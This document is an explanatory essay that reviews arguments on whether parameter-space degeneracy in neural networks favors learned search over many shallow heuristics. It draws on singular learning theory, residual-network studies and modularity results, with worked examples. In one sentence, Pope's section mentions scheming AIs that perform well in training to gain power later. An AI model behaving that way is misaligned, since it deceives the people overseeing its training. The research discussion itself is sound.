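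These tables are discrete, so there is no volume around them to measure. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) therefore replaces each entry in the table with a probability distribution over symbols, and the universal machine draws a symbol from that distribution each time it reads the entry. An ordinary program is the special case where every entry is certain. We can then change a program slightly, for example by making an entry read 0 with probability 99% and 1 with probability 1%, and measure how much the loss increases.

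Changing an entry that the machine never uses has no effect, so that entry is a free parameter. This is a continuous version of the padding argument. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, says the theorem he proved with two others shows that λ is in a sense a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A function with a short program therefore has a low λ, as the case for search requires.

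However, the inequality works in only one direction, so a function that has only long programs may still have a low λ. To show that search has the larger basin, we would need an upper bound on λ for the search solution and a lower bound on λ for the heuristics. A short program for search gives only the upper bound. Murfet himself doesn't regard λ as a useful approximation of program length in neural networks.

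A longer program can have a lower λ by tolerating errors. Suppose the machine misreads an entry with probability *w*, and each misreading ruins the output. The chance of a wrong answer is then proportional to *w*. In this setting the loss scales as the square of that chance, or *w*², so the entry adds 1/2 to λ.

Now suppose the machine does the calculation three times and takes a majority vote. One misreading spoils only one run, so a wrong answer requires at least two misreadings. The chance of a wrong answer is then proportional to *w*² and the loss to *w*⁴, so the entry adds only 1/4 to λ. Murfet and Troiani (2025) use the same effect in *Programs as Singularities* to derive upper bounds on λ for machines that correct their own errors.

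Suppose a program has 1,000 entries, each with two possible symbols and an independent effect on the output. Its λ is 500. If the majority vote needs 100 more entries, which it does not protect, λ falls to 1,000/4 + 100/2 = 300, even though the program is 10% longer and takes about three times as long to run.

For the same reason, Murfet suspects that networks might favor self-repair, in which other components compensate when one fails. He called this an intuition that nobody had checked. Error tolerance could support either side of the dispute. If a dozen overlapping rules vote on each turn in a maze, a fault in one may not matter. A search process that replans after every move can also recover from a wrong turn.

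In the comments on *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, Murfet and Bushnaq also discussed how program length could affect λ in neural networks. Murfet objected that program length usually enters Solomonoff induction through the prior, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing data. In models with continuous parameters, the prior affects only a constant term in the free energy, which the λ log *n* term eventually outgrows. Bushnaq replied that his prior was uniform and that short programs would be favored because they leave more weights free. Murfet accepted this but pointed out that the argument would still only show that λ ≤ *K*. Bushnaq agreed that describing λ as "sort of" program length had been somewhat misleading. For networks that don't feed their outputs back in as inputs, he expected λ to be closer to circuit complexity, the number of basic operations in the smallest circuit that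 performs the task.

### Whether search dominates the posterior

In response to Wentworth's argument, Murfet set aside the details of neural networks and asked whether some general principle of Bayesian statistics favors search in any Bayesian learner whose data include sequences of various lengths. Under such a principle, solutions that run a general-purpose search would tend to hold most of the posterior, the learner's distribution over parameter settings after it has seen the data. This would settle much of the dispute, at least for idealized learners. Later work has produced relevant results, but no such principle.

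Murfet and Troiani prove that two algorithms with identical predictions can have different geometry around them, so the posterior can favor one over the other. This is a precondition for any answer to Murfet's question. Their method is to count, for each entry *i* in a program and each input *x*, the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry ruins the output. If we call this number g_i(*x*), half the second derivative of the loss with respect to entries *i* and *j* is the average of g_i(*x*) × g_j(*x*) over the inputs. (Strictly speaking, this holds for a polynomial that has the same geometry as the loss.)

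If entries *i* and *j* belong to two rules that never apply to the same input, the product is always zero. The Hessian then splits into one block for each rule, and the ranks of the blocks add. This supports the break-even count's assumption that the numbers of parameters constrained by separate rules add, at least when the rules don't overlap and the constraints are measured by the Hessian. A search core that every task uses would form one block, whose rank could be anything up to its number of parameters. Murfet and Troiani did not study a program that searches, and their most detailed example is a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A.

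Bushnaq's finished work provides a guarantee about prediction. For a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over its parameters, *From SLT to AIT* proves that after *n* examples

total error ≤ error of the reference network + *n*ε + log₂(V_total / V_match(ε)).

The reference network can be any setting of the parameters. V_total is the volume of the whole parameter space, and V_match(ε) is the volume of all settings whose outputs match the reference network's to within ε on every possible input. The last term is the number of bits needed to specify the reference network, so the learner will predict nearly as well as any good solution whose matching settings fill enough of the space. This result holds even if later inputs follow a different distribution from earlier ones, unlike the standard results of singular learning theory.

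If a search solution has a large volume in this sense, the theorem guarantees that the learner will predict about as well as search would. It doesn't imply that the learner's posterior consists mostly of networks that search, because a different mechanism with an even larger volume could predict just as well.

Murfet has suggested that error correction might help answer this question. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a policy that takes effective control of its environment may be able to undo its own mistakes. Small changes to its parameters would then matter less, and its λ would be lower. This could connect degeneracy to goal-directed behavior, but so far it is only a suggestion.

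### Better performance is a separate pressure

Thane Ruthenis argued in response to Wentworth that a network could also learn search because search performs better. Agents in the real world often face new situations, so they can't have memorized the right response. If failure is fatal, this selects for generality directly, whether or not general solutions use fewer parameters. Training that rarely repeats an example has a similar effect.

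Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of this pressure. They measure optimization power in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the candidate policies. Training has *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. It can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search process that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation the network encounters, and divide the rest among the *N* situations. The best choice of *x* is the one that maximizes

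(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, suppose *P* = 10,000 bits, and building a search process that contributes 20 bits per situation uses 3,000 of them. With 100 situations, the total is 100 bits per situation without search and 70 + 20 = 90 with it. With 1,000 situations, it is 10 bits without search and 7 + 20 = 27 with it. Search gives the higher total when there are more than 150 situations. This toy model assumes that the number of bits used to build the search process doesn't depend on *N*, the number of situations. It resembles the break-even count, but it is about how well a network performs after a given amount of training and doesn't involve free parameters.

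In the free energy formula, *F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*, performance affects only the first term and degeneracy only the second, so we can compare their effects. Suppose that specialized rules fail on 1% of new mazes, that each failure adds 1 nat to the loss, and that search never fails. Over a million mazes, search's better performance lowers the free energy by 10,000 nats, while saving 140,000 parameters, as in the break-even count, lowers it by about 967,000 nats. Over a billion mazes, better performance lowers it by ten million nats and the saved parameters by only about 1.45 million.

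Finding a search process inside a network trained on a constant stream of new problems would not show that degeneracy favored it, because search could have developed simply by improving training performance. A better test would be a task on which search and specialized heuristics can both get a perfect training score. Hubinger and colleagues describe one such case, in which a network trains on a single long maze. The network could memorize the turns, so being able to solve other mazes would not improve its training score. If it learned to solve them anyway, training performance could not be the reason. Degeneracy could be, but so could some other inductive bias.

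## The case that many shallow heuristics are more degenerate

The break-even count compares how many parameters search and heuristics need. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that the number of ways a network can arrange those parameters also matters. He made this argument in a 2023 comment on Joe Carlsmith's report about scheming AIs, which perform well in training in order to gain power later.

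Pope starts from the principle that every computation a network performs constrains its parameters, because some circuit (a group of connected units) has to carry it out. He contrasts this with measuring simplicity by program length, since a short program can run for a long time, but a network needs working circuitry for each step it executes.

He then considers a problem that a network could solve either with one circuit of depth *n*, meaning *n* layers that have to work one after another, or with two parallel circuits of depth *n*/2. Both solutions set the same number of parameters. Pope claims that far more parameter settings implement the parallel one, because each short circuit can sit higher or lower in the network independently of the other, while the parts of the serial circuit have to keep fixed relative depths. He concludes that networks probably have a significant bias toward short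 computations.

This argument compares serial and parallel circuits, so it applies to search and heuristics only to the extent that search is serial. The maze search from earlier is mostly serial, because the network can't mark the squares two steps from the start until it has marked those one step away. Rules like "turn left at the blue wall" can all run at the same time. But a search can do a lot of work in parallel within each step, and a rule may need several steps to recognize a blue wall. Pope expects networks to learn flexible reasoning, mainly from training data that contain examples of it.

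### Counting placements

Pope gives no numbers, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a network has 24 layers and a solution has eight steps, each of which fits in one layer. If the steps form a chain, each must be in a later layer than the one before, whereas eight independent rules can each go in any layer, and several can share one.

The answer depends on whether a chain can skip layers. In most modern networks it can, because each layer adds its output to a running total, where an intermediate result can stay until a later layer uses it. Pope's phrase about fixed relative depths suggests a stricter version, in which the chain must occupy adjacent layers.

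| Solution | Placements if chains can skip layers | Placements if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of eight steps | C(24,8) = 735,471 | 17 |
| Two independent chains of four steps | C(24,4)² = 112,911,876 | 21² = 441 |
| Eight one-step rules | 24⁸ ≈ 110 billion | 24⁸ ≈ 110 billion |

Here C(24,8) is the number of ways to choose 8 layers out of 24. If chains can skip layers, the two short chains have about 154 times as many placements as the long one, an advantage of 7 bits. The eight rules have about 150,000 times as many, or 17 bits. Most of that factor comes from the 8! = 40,320 ways to order eight things. If chains can't skip layers, the advantage is about 5 bits for the two short chains and 33 bits for the rules.

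The example assumes that the problem has a parallel solution. If every step needs the result of the previous one, the steps can't be rearranged. The example also assumes that each part can work equally well in any layer, although early layers may not yet have the information that a rule needs.

### Extra copies and free directions

Each placement is its own region of parameter space. If a solution has *M* placements with equal volumes, its total volume is *M* times that of one placement at every tolerance. This doesn't change the learning coefficient λ. In *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (2023), λ is the limit of log V(ε)/log ε as ε goes to zero, and adding log *M* to the numerator doesn't affect the limit. The definition in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) leads to the same result. The learning coefficient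 of a whole parameter space is the lowest of the local ones, so identical copies don't change it.

A free direction is different because it lowers λ by 1/2 compared with an ordinary constrained direction, and this is worth more as data accumulate. With *M* copies, the free energy of a solution becomes

F ≈ nL + λ log n − log M.

The last term doesn't depend on the number of training examples *n*. If the two short chains need one more effective parameter than the long chain, their 154-fold advantage in placements disappears at 154² examples, or about 24,000. The eight rules would keep their advantage up to about 22 billion examples if they needed one extra parameter, but only up to about 150,000 if they needed two.

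Pope's argument therefore helps the case for heuristics most if the two solutions need the same number of parameters, which defenders of search deny. In the break-even example, 200 specialized rules needed 140,000 more parameters than search. If each rule could go in any of the 24 layers, it would gain log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, for a total of about 920 bits. With a million training examples, the penalty for each effective parameter is about 10 bits, so the penalty for the extra parameters is about 1.4 million bits. Splitting the rules into smaller movable pieces would help, but even if every parameter could be placed in any layer independently, each would gain only 4.6 bits, less than half its penalty.

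Neurons can also trade places within a layer. *Swap and Scale* notes that a hidden layer with *N* neurons has *N*! such rearrangements, none of which change what the network does. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, that is more than 10^2,567 copies. But search and heuristics both have these copies, so they cancel when we compare volumes. (They don't cancel exactly if some neurons are idle, because swapping two idle neurons leads back to the same region. A solution with more working neurons then has more copies, but it also has more weights to get right.)

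The same blog post describes a second symmetry, which does produce free directions. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so we can multiply its incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the result. This symmetry lowers λ, but it too is available to both kinds of solution.

Separate copies are sometimes connected. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, one extra neuron per layer can be enough to join the copies that come from swapping neurons into a single connected set. Different placements of a step can also be connected. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each have a neuron that computes the same step, and they add *p* and *q* times the result to the running total. If no layer needs the result in between, only *p* + *q* matters, so we can gradually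 move the step from one layer to the other.

The slide is a free direction, but while both neurons contribute, both sets of incoming weights have to be right. If the neuron in layer 5 does the whole computation, the neuron in layer 6 can be off, which leaves most of its weights free. The points along the path are therefore less degenerate than the placements at its ends, so connecting the placements doesn't lower λ.

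### Short paths in residual networks

As evidence for a bias toward short computations, Pope cites *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running total. Information can go through a block or around it, so a network with three blocks has 2³ = 8 paths from input to output, and one with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴.

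Veit and colleagues deleted individual layers from trained image classifiers. In a network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, as it would if they were removing models from an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are combined).

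They also measured how much of the training signal reached the first layer through paths of different lengths. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the paths. A network they trained using mainly such paths had an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

These results suggest that training relies on short paths, but for a different reason than Pope's. The signal shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through, so long paths received little of it. Gradient descent could therefore favor short paths even if they took up no more of parameter space than long ones.

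Another of their experiments is more relevant to the placement count. They reordered blocks in a trained network, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. A block can evidently do some of its job at a depth where it was never trained. The reordered networks had higher error, though, so they were not exact copies of the original. Further training might have closed the gap, which would matter because Pope's argument allows the weights to differ from one placement to another.

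*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compared deep and parallel designs with 1.7 million parameters each. Two 110-layer networks had error rates of 6.61% and 6.37% on a standard set of small photographs. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42%, while an 8-layer network with 23 had 7.37%. On this task, a parallel solution could match a serial one without extra parameters, although the shallowest design did worse. The experimenters chose each design in advance, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of solution training would find in a network that had room for both.

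In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) formalized the ensemble interpretation by proving that a residual network's output is a sum of contributions from single blocks, pairs of blocks, and so on. With 24 blocks, there are 24 contributions from single blocks, 276 from pairs, and at least 735,471 from sets of eight. The eight-step chain also has 735,471 placements, because that is the number of ways to choose eight layers out of 24. However, Dherin and Munn say the analogy with an ensemble is inexact because the paths share parameters. This sharing also means that a network with millions of paths doesn't have room for millions of independent heuristics.

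How much the long paths matter depends on how strongly each block contributes. Suppose each set of the 24 blocks makes one contribution, and all contributions have the same size and direction before scaling. If we multiply every block's output by 1/24, the single-block contributions add up to 1 and the eight-block ones to only about 1/150,000. If we multiply by 1/√24 instead, the totals are 4.9 and 2.2. In Dherin and Munn's experiments, networks of *n* blocks were consistently more accurate with a factor closer to 1/√*n* than to 1/*n*. So the large number of short paths doesn't make long ones negligible.

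Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for the same pattern in language models by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, although it still affected the prediction of the next word. They also found no evidence that models used more layers to answer questions that required more steps of reasoning.

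That is roughly what we would expect if networks preferred shallow computation. But the layers in the first half seemed to build on one another, and Csordás and colleagues found pairs in which one layer used the other's output directly. They also describe an effect unrelated to volume that could weaken later layers. The running total grows from layer to layer, so a later layer needs larger weights to change it by the same proportion, and most training procedures penalize large weights.

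Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted a formula to about 200 data points from language models of different sizes. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. It would fall this way if many similar layers estimated the same thing and their independent errors partly canceled. Liu and colleagues think this averaging is the likely explanation, though they can't rule out others.

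Layers that all estimate the same thing are not a collection of different heuristics, and they needn't be more degenerate than a single layer that does the whole job. If the output is the average of one number from each of 24 layers, only the average has to be right, so 23 directions are free. If one layer supplies the output and the other 23 are idle, 23 parameters are also free.

Averaging is also compatible with serial computation. Liu and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about where the Space Needle is, and found that an early group of layers retrieves information about the building and a later group extracts "Seattle". They suggest that layers may average their errors within each group while different groups do different jobs. A search process could likewise have a few serial stages, each spread over many layers.

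### Errors in long chains

Pope also gives a reason to prefer shallow solutions that doesn't depend on placements. Any step of reasoning could fail, so it is best to take as few sequential steps as possible. We can apply the same idea to parameters. A small error in an early weight passes through all the later steps, and if they magnify it, the early weight has to be more precise. Shallow rules would then tolerate larger changes to their weights and have larger basins, even with the same number of parameters.

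Suppose each of the eight steps has one constrained parameter and doubles any error it receives. An error in the first step grows by a factor of 2⁷ = 128 by the end, so the first parameter needs a window 128 times narrower than the last. The second needs a window 64 times narrower, and so on. Multiplying these factors gives 2^28, so the chain has 28 bits less volume than eight one-step rules whose windows are all as wide as the chain's last window. With a million training examples, this difference is equivalent to almost three effective parameters.

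This effect could be much larger than that of the number of placements, because it applies to every parameter in a step. With 100 parameters per step, the difference is 2,800 bits, while the advantage in placements is still 17 bits. The difference also grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. As with the placements, though, the narrower windows reduce the volume by a fixed factor and leave λ unchanged.

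The effect of depth also changes sign if the steps shrink errors. If each step halved the error it received, the eight-step chain would have 28 bits more volume than the rules. A step that rounds its input to the nearest whole number removes small errors completely, so the weights before it can vary slightly without changing the output, which does lower λ. A maze search that stores each square as either marked or unmarked could work this way.

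Specialization also loosens the tolerances on parameters, regardless of depth. In the break-even example, suppose that all tasks are equally common and each rule is used in only one. With 200 tasks and a million training examples, each rule is tested on 5,000 examples, so its parameters need about 6 bits each instead of 10. The parameters of the search core still need 10 bits each, because every example uses them. Counting bits instead of parameters raises the break-even point from 53 tasks to 77, but search still needs far fewer bits than heuristics at 200 tasks.

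Overlapping rules can also compensate for one another's errors, as long as they don't all make the same ones. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, studied small models in which each of *L* layers makes a prediction from the same examples and the output is the average. They showed that the loss is

C + (A − C)/L,

where *C* is the error that the layers share and *A* − *C* comes from the differences between their errors. If *A* is 0.10 and *C* is 0.02, averaging 24 layers reduces the loss from 0.10 to about 0.023, but no number of layers gets it below 0.02. A dozen rules that all depend on the same blue wall would fail together if someone painted it green.

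Nobody seems to have shown that shallow heuristics have looser tolerances than search in trained networks, and Pope offers no proof or experiment for his claim about parallel circuits. The closest evidence on whether errors compound comes from toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate a 128-layer network whose layers all had the same weights. The imitators had between 6 and 48 layers, so each layer had to do the work of more than one of the original's layers. If the layers' errors had all pushed in the same direction, the loss should have fallen in proportion to 1/depth². With independent errors, it should have fallen in proportion to 1/depth³, which is roughly what happened by the end of training. The errors in these serial computations therefore partly canceled. But Liu and colleagues compared networks of different depths and didn't measure how precisely each weight had to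 be set.

A direct test would need a task that a network can solve with either a long chain or several short circuits that have the same number of parameters. Researchers could build both solutions by hand in the same architecture, add noise to the weights of each step, and measure how quickly the output gets worse. To compare the basins, they would need to estimate volumes instead of λ, for example with Scherlis and Belrose's method. They would also need to multiply each volume by the number of placements, since an estimate around one solution doesn't include its copies elsewhere. Finally, they could train the network from many random starting points and count how often each solution appears.

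## How unused dimensions, synchronized units and modules free parameters

The comparisons so far have assumed how many parameters a rule or a search process constrains. We could check those numbers if we knew what makes a parameter free inside a network. Bushnaq and colleagues described three structures that free parameters and worked out how many free directions each one adds. They expect real networks to have other sources of degeneracy.

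As an example, take a layer of four units that feeds into a layer of three. Every unit in the first layer connects to every unit in the second, so there are 12 weights between them. (The example leaves out biases.)

### Three structures inside a layer

Suppose the first layer has four units, and the third always outputs the sum of what the first two output. The layer then carries only three independent values. Lowering a second-layer unit's weight on the third unit by some amount and raising its weights on the first two by the same amount leaves its total input unchanged. The second layer has three units, so there are three free directions, and the 12 weights between the layers provide at most 9 effective parameters. In general, each such redundancy among a layer's outputs adds as many free directions as the next layer has units.

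The redundancy can be approximate. At a tolerance of ε, a combination of outputs counts as unused if its typical size is below √ε, which is 0.01 when ε = 0.0001. If its typical size is 0.001, the weights applied to it can change by about 10 before the loss rises by ε.

These weights are free only on the training data. In a new maze, the third unit's output might not equal the sum of the other two, and then the weights would matter. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a common training penalty on large weights reduces this problem by pushing weights toward zero if they act only on combinations of outputs that never vary in training.

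Free directions can also come from changes that don't affect later layers. Suppose the output depends on two second-layer units only through the difference between their inputs. Adding the same amount to both inputs doesn't change the output, and each of the four first-layer units can supply that amount, so there are four free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each unit's input. Each combination of second-layer inputs along which the gradient is zero for every training input adds as many directions as the first layer has units. They warn that these directions may not be completely free, because gradients describe only small changes. If we subtract enough from both inputs to switch one of the units off, the output no longer depends only on the difference.

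We can't always add the two counts, because the same direction can be included in both. If the first layer's outputs span three dimensions and the gradients span two, at most 3 × 2 = 6 weights are constrained, so at least six directions are free. Adding three and four would give seven.

The last of the three structures involves ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same training inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronized. Let two such units receive inputs *p* and *q*, and let a unit in the next layer read them with weights *u* and *v*. Whenever they are on, it receives *up* + *vq*. Now change the first unit's input to *p* + *tq* and the weight *v* to *v* − *tu*. The next unit receives

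*u*(*p* + *tq*) + (*v* − *tu*)*q* = *up* + *vq*,

the same as before. So *t* is free, as long as the change doesn't affect when the first unit switches on. We can also mix the first unit into the second, so a synchronized pair adds two free directions to the scaling symmetry that every ReLU unit has.

A block of *s* synchronized units has *s*² free directions in total. If the four units in the example all switch on for different inputs, they have four free directions, one for scaling each unit. Two synchronized pairs have 4 + 4 = 8, and one block of four has 16. A block has fewer free directions if its inputs are redundant.

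Synchronization also frees parameters in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that choose which earlier words to draw information from. If two 64-dimensional heads always attend to the same places, they have 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions beyond those that every head has.

If all the units in a layer are synchronized, the layer behaves like a plain matrix on the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues show that such a layer adds almost nothing to the effective parameter count. A network can therefore pass values along with almost no increase in that count, while each new nonlinear operation increases it.

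So a network leaves more parameters free if it keeps track of fewer variables and performs fewer distinct operations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't apply this to search, and it isn't obvious which maze network would leave more parameters free. If a network had 200 rules with a detector each, few of the detectors would be synchronized, because they would switch on in different situations. But the path search needs to record which squares it has marked. If it uses one unit per square, a maze of 100 squares needs 100 units that switch on for different inputs.

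The same free directions let us rewrite the network with fewer connections. In the first example, we can set all three weights on the redundant unit to zero and adjust the weights on the other two to compensate. Synchronized units allow a similar change. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that every free direction from redundant outputs or synchronization, apart from the ordinary scaling symmetry, corresponds to at least one pair of variables in adjacent layers that don't interact in the rewritten network. They call this interaction sparsity. Their result guarantees that a degenerate network has a sparse description, even if its actual weights look densely connected.

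### Features and discarded information

An earlier result counts features, meaning the quantities that a network computes from its input. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, use the example of a network with three parameters,

*f*(*x*) = θ₀ + θ₁*x* + θ₂ cos *x*.

The network's features are the constant 1, *x* and cos *x*. If the network fits its training data perfectly, the Hessian of its loss is proportional to a 3 × 3 matrix of the overlaps between features. Each entry is the product of two features, summed over the training inputs.

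If the features don't overlap, the off-diagonal entries are zero, and each feature's size sets the curvature along its own parameter. If they do overlap, we can find combinations that don't, and the sizes of these combinations give the curvatures. A combination with size zero gives a flat direction. For example, if every training input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, cos *x* stays between 0.995 and 1, so it is nearly the same feature as the constant. Raising θ₀ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount then hardly changes the output. With training inputs between −10 and 10, the same adjustment would change the output a lot.

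The basin is therefore broader if the network has fewer or smaller independent features. A feature's size is a sum over the training data, so a feature active on only a few examples is small. This means the parameters of specialized rules can vary more within the basin. But rules that respond to unrelated parts of the picture are independent features, so each one adds a constrained direction.

One commenter objected that the example is unusually simple because the output is linear in the parameters, so the features don't change when the parameters do. Bushnaq replied that the calculation treats any network as one big linear layer for very small changes in its parameters. He called the result a suggestive hint about how to define a feature, and said that the connection to basin breadth holds only to second order. Like the Hessian, it therefore misses quartic directions.

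Networks can have fewer independent features because they discard information. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) starts from the usual count, in which *N* parameters and *k* training examples leave a solution surface of *N* − *k* dimensions. This count assumes that each example constrains the parameters independently. To test for independence, Hebbar uses each example's behavioral gradient, which lists how the output on that example responds to each parameter. If one behavioral gradient is a linear combination of the others, its example adds no new constraint to first order, and the surface can have more dimensions.

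Suppose a network with 1,000 parameters and one output is trained on 100 mazes. In 50 of them, a blue wall is on the left and the correct move is to turn left. An early stage with 20 parameters detects the wall and passes on nothing else, so these 50 mazes look identical to every later layer. Their behavioral gradients are therefore identical for all the later parameters and can differ only in the first 20. These 50 mazes impose at most 21 independent constraints, and the other 50 bring the total to at most 71. The loss therefore has no curvature in at least 929 directions, instead of the usual 900.

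The effect is stronger if the network discards the information early, because fewer parameters come before that point. A ReLU unit that switches off strengthens the effect further, since it can also zero the gradients for earlier parameters.

This seems to favor heuristics, because a rule about a blue wall can ignore the rest of the picture from the start. A path search has to keep the whole layout until it has found a route. But a network made of many rules has to keep every fact that any of its rules uses. If 200 rules look for 200 different landmarks, the network as a whole may discard less than a search process that needs only the positions of walls and ignores their colors. (Hebbar does not make this comparison.)

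A commenter doubted that dependent gradients always come from lost information. Hebbar replied that dependent gradients are strong evidence of lost information, but not proof, and asked for other plausible causes. The commenter then argued that "information loss" might be little more than another name for dependent gradients.

Hebbar's own experiments were less encouraging. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, neither the number of dimensions nor the complexity of the circuit predicted well which solution training found. As he added parameters beyond what the task needed, training found solutions with extra flat directions less often, which he guessed was because the number of less flat basins had grown. He had originally thought that simple circuits directly caused flat basins, but after the experiments he thought the connection was much looser. The argument for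 search depends on that connection, although networks this small are weak evidence about large ones.

### Why separate modules might have more freedom

A module is a part of a network whose internal variables interact much more with one another than with the rest of the network. In *principles for alignment agency projects*, Wentworth gave an intuitive argument that modules make basins broader. A lot happens inside each module, but only a few values pass between modules, so there should be many ways to change the inside of a module without changing those values, and therefore without affecting the network's performance.

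A commenter, Steven, replied that this is just as true of a network with no modules, because the whole network is then one big module and its inside can change in many ways without changing its output. Someone answered that a network needs several modules to be modular at all. Another commenter thought this missed the point, because Wentworth still had to show that two modules with *n*/2 parameters each have more freedom than one with *n*. If anything, two modules might seem to have less, because the network has to produce particular values in two places instead of one. This commenter preferred a less direct explanation, that modules pass on short summaries of what they compute and a network that discards information tends to have a broader basin.

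Bushnaq and colleagues later supplied part of the missing step by asking whether moving along one free direction affects whether another stays free. For the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂², it does, so the two directions give only one degree of freedom. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is an intermediate case, with an effective parameter count of 0.5 and therefore 1.5 degrees of freedom.

If two modules don't affect each other, free directions in one can't block free directions in the other like this. If each module has 1,000 parameters and 400 degrees of freedom, together they have 800 degrees of freedom. The same set of free directions in one tangled network could give fewer. This only partly answers Steven's objection, because a tangled network might have more free directions to begin with.

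Modules usually exchange some information. Suppose one part of the maze network detects walls and another plans the route. The planner reads a few of the detector's internal values, such as whether there is a wall ahead. These values, along with the detector's inputs and outputs, form its interaction surface. A change inside the detector is guaranteed not to interfere with the planner's free directions only if it leaves the whole surface the same on every training input. Each additional value the planner reads further constrains the detector.

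Bushnaq and colleagues handle this by adding a penalty to the detector's loss for any change in those values. If the connections between the modules are held fixed, the effective parameter count of the whole network is then the planner's count plus the count for the detector with its extra constraints.

The strength of a connection matters too. If the planner reads a value through a weight *w*, a change in that value affects the loss in proportion to *w*². At a tolerance of ε, the squared change in the value can therefore be as large as ε/*w*². A weaker link allows a larger change, and below *w* = √ε the link has no noticeable effect. If a link of strength 1 removes γ̃ degrees of freedom, a link of strength *w* removes

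γ = (1 − 2 log *w* / log ε) γ̃.

At a tolerance of ε = 10^−4, a link of *w* = 0.1 gives log *w* / log ε = 1/4, so it removes half as many degrees of freedom as a link of 1. A link of 0.01 removes none. At a tolerance of 10^−8, the link of 0.01 removes half as many as a link of 1. Two parts of a network can therefore be separate modules at one tolerance and connected at another.

The logarithm also means that several weak links can remove as many degrees of freedom as one strong link. At ε = 10^−4, for example, two links of strength 0.1 remove as many as one of strength 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for modules by dividing the network to minimize the sum of the logarithms of the link strengths, each measured relative to √ε. They regard the formula as a rough starting point because it assumes that the links impose independent constraints and would each remove the same number of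 degrees of freedom at full strength.

The conclusion that modular networks have lower effective parameter counts holds only "all else equal". Modularity might raise the count for some other reason, or the task might have no good modular solution. The calculation also keeps the weights between modules fixed, but changing them could create more free directions or interfere with existing ones.

This omission is large if there are many modules. Two layers of 100 units each have 10,000 weights between them. If the layers are divided into two equal modules, 5,000 of these weights run between modules, and if they are divided into ten, 9,000 do. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cannot confidently conclude that more separated networks have lower counts overall, though they know of no compelling reason why tangled networks would have an advantage.

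### Reuse against separation

Bushnaq and colleagues don't say whether their argument favors search or heuristics. Separate heuristics seem to be a good example of modules that barely interact, because each rule has its own detector and their outputs combine only where the network chooses a move. A shared search process has less internal freedom because it has to produce the right values for every part of the network that uses it, in a much wider range of situations. Sharing doesn't necessarily enlarge the interaction surface, since three output values impose three constraints whether two parts read them or two hundred do.

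Suppose each rule uses 20 units in one layer and 20 in the next, with 400 weights between them. Suppose also that its outputs span only five dimensions, and its gradients another five, because it handles a narrow range of situations. By the product rule for redundant outputs and gradients, it then constrains at most 5 × 5 = 25 of its weights. A search core of the same size serves every task and might constrain all 400.

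A weight from rule A to rule B affects the output only if A is active on an input where B helps determine the output. If no two rules are ever active together, the weights between rules are free, at least for changes too small to switch a rule on by mistake. If the rules are often active together, the product rule applies to the whole layer. Ten rules then span 50 dimensions on each side and could constrain as many as 50 × 50 = 2,500 weights.

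| Tasks | Separate rules, never active together | Separate rules, often active together | Shared search core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 250 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 16 | 400 | 6,400 | 400 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 400 |

These are the largest numbers of constrained weights that the product rule allows, and they exclude the parameters that specify a goal for the search process. If we counted all weights, search would need fewer than the heuristics from the second task on. If we count only constrained weights, search needs fewer from the seventeenth task on when the rules never overlap, and from the fifth in the worst case when they do. So the result of the comparison could depend on which weights Bushnaq and colleagues hold fixed.

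Overlap also benefits heuristics, because rules that influence the same move can compensate for one another's errors. Judging by the table, this overlap may also add constraints on the weights between the rules. A collection of rules would free the most parameters if each situation triggered only one rule, but then no other rule could correct a mistake.

### Whether training produces modules and reuse

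If degeneracy strongly favored modules, we would expect to find them in trained networks. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) found that the weights of networks trained on images were more modular than those of comparable random networks, according to Bushnaq and colleagues. However, McDougall and colleagues point out that the size of a weight doesn't reliably show how much signal passes through it. For example, two strong connections can cancel each other out, so clusters of weights may not match the parts that work separately.

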